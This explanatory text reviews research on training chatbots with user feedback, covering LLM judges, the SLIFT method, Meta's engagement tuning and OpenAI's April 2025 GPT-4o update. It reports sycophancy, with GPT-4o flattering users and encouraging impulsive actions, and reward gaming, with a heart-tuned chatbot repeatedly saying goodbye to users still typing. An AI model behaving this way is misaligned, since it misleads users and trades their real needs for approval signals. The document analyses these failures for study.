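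Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, trace part of the problem to the scoring. They took answers to 500 hard questions in subjects such as programming and mathematics, and had the language model Gemini 3 Flash plant four kinds of error in them, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. This gave 2,000 answers with known faults. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then each tried to improve every answer, once with a simulated user's explanation of the fault and once without. The researchers repeated the comparison on 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

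A third model, which saw the complaint, checked whether each revision had fixed the fault. It also served as a judge, comparing the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The last column covers only cases in which the revision made with feedback fixed the fault and the other did not, so a judge should always have picked it:

| Model and errors | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge picked the only fixed answer |
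|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 54% |

(One passage of the paper gives 42.7% and 77.9% for Qwen3-8B on planted errors.)

Even a bare statement that the answer was wrong raised the repair rate from 86.3% to 89.7% for Gemini and from 49.2% to 59.5% for Qwen.

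The judge was least reliable on faults that a strong model could not find for itself. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it picked the fixed answer 87.7% of the time if it could repair the same fault with or without feedback, and 72.2% of the time if it could do so only with feedback. A complaint is most valuable when it contains something the model doesn't know, but a similar model is then less likely to notice the improvement when judging.

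The evidence from planted errors is strong, because the faults are known and people's checks of the repairs mostly agreed with the model's (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). On real complaints the kappa was only 0.24, and "fixed" means little more than that the revision did what the user asked. A model that was given the request has an obvious advantage by that standard.

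The researchers had also used a model to filter the real complaints, keeping only the 47.9% that should apply to anyone asking the same question. Unfiltered feedback may therefore be as noisy as Liu and colleagues found. The study tested only whether a complaint helps to repair the answer it was about, not whether training on it improves later answers.

### Corrections, preferences and changes of subject

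Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe for four, gets one for two, and replies, "That only serves two. Could you make it vegan? And which wine goes with it?" The chatbot should give a recipe for four to everyone who asks for one, but most of those users don't ask for a vegan dish, and the wine is a new question. Training on the whole message could make the chatbot's recipes vegan by default.

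*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes SLIFT, a system that splits users' feedback messages into parts and treats each part according to its type. A part is a "Fix" if every fully valid answer to the original request must satisfy it, a "Spec" if it is compatible with the request but optional, and "Null" if it gives no reliable guidance. In 15,000 interactions with real users, one model classified 19.4% of the parts as Fix, 42.9% as Spec and 37.7% as Null. A separate language model agreed with 83% to 85% of these classifications.

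SLIFT trains two small add-ons to the original model. One, the Generalist, learns to answer without seeing the feedback as the original model would if it had been told the Fix requirements. Its loss is

distance from the model told the requirements + 0.5 × distance from the original model,

where distance measures how far their predictions for each next piece of text differ. The second term discourages changes that the feedback doesn't call for. The other add-on, the Specialist, reads the request and the Generalist's answer and decides whether to keep the answer or suggest a refinement of the kind it has learned from Spec feedback.

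The table shows results for Qwen3-8B after training on the real users' messages. IFEval measures how often an answer follows every checkable instruction in a prompt, and AlpacaEval 2.0 how often a judge model prefers it to a reference answer, adjusted for length:

| Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 44.5% |
| On answers rewritten after feedback | 81.8% | 43.4% |
| To prefer the rewritten answers to the originals | 82.0% | 43.8% |
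| On whole follow-up messages | 79.8% | 41.8% |
| SLIFT, with Fix and Spec both changing the default | 82.9% | 44.6% |
| SLIFT, with Fix only | 84.4% | 47.0% |
| Full SLIFT | 86.4% | 47.7% |

The three methods that don't sort the feedback made the model worse. Differences in training may be part of the reason. The two that used rewritten answers took much larger steps and made more passes through the data, and none of the three had SLIFT's penalty for moving away from the original model.

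Comparing the versions of SLIFT with each other is fairer. For Qwen, ignoring people's optional preferences worked better than making them the default for everyone. On a second model, Ministral3-14B, those two versions did about equally well, but full SLIFT again did best. Training the Specialist without examples of answers it should leave alone caused the largest loss, cutting Qwen's IFEval score from 86.4% to 72.2%.

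These users were reacting to answers from GPT models, not the models being trained. Li and colleagues tested a second round in which Qwen learned from feedback on its own new answers, but a language model simulated the users. Qwen's average score on a separate benchmark rose from 49.2 to 53.1 and then to 54.9. Another model rated 97.0% of such simulated feedback as relevant, specific and actionable, compared with 50.4% of real feedback, so the system would probably learn less from live users.

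### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

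The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and incorporated fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

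New training signals that are harmless separately can together cause training to favour a worse answer. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.2 points above a flattering one. Two new signals, each with a weight of 0.3, score the flattering answer 0.4 points higher. Adding either one reduces the candid answer's lead by 0.12, to 0.08, so training still favours it. With both, the reduction is 0.24, and training favours the flattering answer.

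It is unclear how new OpenAI's use of ratings was. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a commentary on the episode, quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who understood this to be the first time the company had added a reward based on user ratings. He considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, mentions ratings as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models.

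People probably did like the answers they gave a thumbs-up, so the clicks weren't misclicks. They were errors only as labels for "this answer helped me", but those errors were systematic, so collecting more clicks would not have cancelled them out.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares them with users of the old one, people seemed to like the update. That test relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it had the same bias as the new reward signal. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, and later called that the wrong decision.

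The company then said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even when the A/B tests looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned trials with volunteers before some releases. It also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It promised users more control over the chatbot's personality because one default could not suit 500 million weekly users. More control would help people who want long answers, but it would not necessarily reduce sycophancy, since some users would choose a flattering personality.

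### When the model's answers change the feedback

Training a model on approval changes its answers, and people's reactions to the new answers become its next training data. Within single sessions, trainers scored the same action differently depending on the learner's earlier behavior. In a deployed system, the kinds of conversation and the mix of users can change as well.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which messages would get a heart. They gave its score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and randomly assigned users of Meta AI to the three resulting chatbots. Hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3, while helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%.

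The chatbot had also learned to say goodbye more often. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The share of replies with "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8% in the two tuned versions, which also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In some conversations, the version with the larger weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was still typing. When conversations end early, the company also loses later messages that might have shown what the user needed.

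The significance test treated the million prompts for each version as independent, although many must have come from the same users. If the effective sample were about 15% smaller, the 9.7% rise would no longer be statistically significant. The 28% rise would remain significant even if the effective sample were an eighth as large.

Learning from users directly can still work better than learning from a model of them. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two in live tests of a video recommender. Training on users' own behaviour raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model. According to the paper, direct signals reduce the risk of a system exploiting flaws in the reward model. But a chatbot can also exploit flaws in the direct signals, as the goodbyes show.

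Nie and colleagues give the fullest account of repeated training on live traffic. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta released eight new versions of its character model on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, each trained partly on conversations with earlier versions. In seven-day A/B tests, seven of the eight increased both the breadth of engagement (how regularly people chatted), by up to 8.8%, and its depth (how much they chatted), by up to 19.4%.

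The main reward came from trained annotators' comparisons, because users' signals remained noisy even after heavy filtering. Meta tried five such signals and kept two: thumbs-up reactions and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. It used them only to select examples for supervised training.

The reward models went out of date quickly. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted 60.8% of annotators' choices in live chats from that month's batch, but only 50.3%, 50.0% and 51.3% in the next three batches, which is about chance level. On answers to stored conversations, its accuracy fell from 72.5% to between 56% and 58%. Nie and colleagues attribute the difference to the changing nature of live conversation. Adding each new batch to the training data restored accuracy on that batch without lowering it on the old ones.

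The remedy of training on prompts from the latest version's conversations resembles DAgger, which collects corrections in the situations that the current policy produces. When Meta trained the same starting model on these prompts instead of older ones, depth of engagement was 10.6% higher and breadth 1.6% higher.

Version 12, the only failure among the eight, illustrates the risk of optimizing too far against a reward model. The reward model built from user traffic scored the new version's answers above those of its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but the one built from internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. With real users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a large gap between the two models' win rates as a warning and aims for a win rate of about 60%, and no more than 65%.

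None of these checks shows whether the people giving feedback still represent the system's original users. Suppose the chatbot gives everyone short answers, and half of the users who prefer long ones leave. Now 75% of the remaining users prefer short answers, and the fitted gap rises from 0.41 to 1.10. If half of the remaining users who prefer long answers then leave, support for short answers rises to 86% and the gap to 1.79. Each new batch of comparisons seems to confirm the original decision to give short answers, even though every comparison is honest.

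Meta's measure of breadth can detect such departures because it averages over everyone in a test group, including people who stop chatting. The measure of depth counts only those who chatted, so it can rise just because casual users have left. But each test lasted seven days, too short to detect people who gradually stop chatting over several months.
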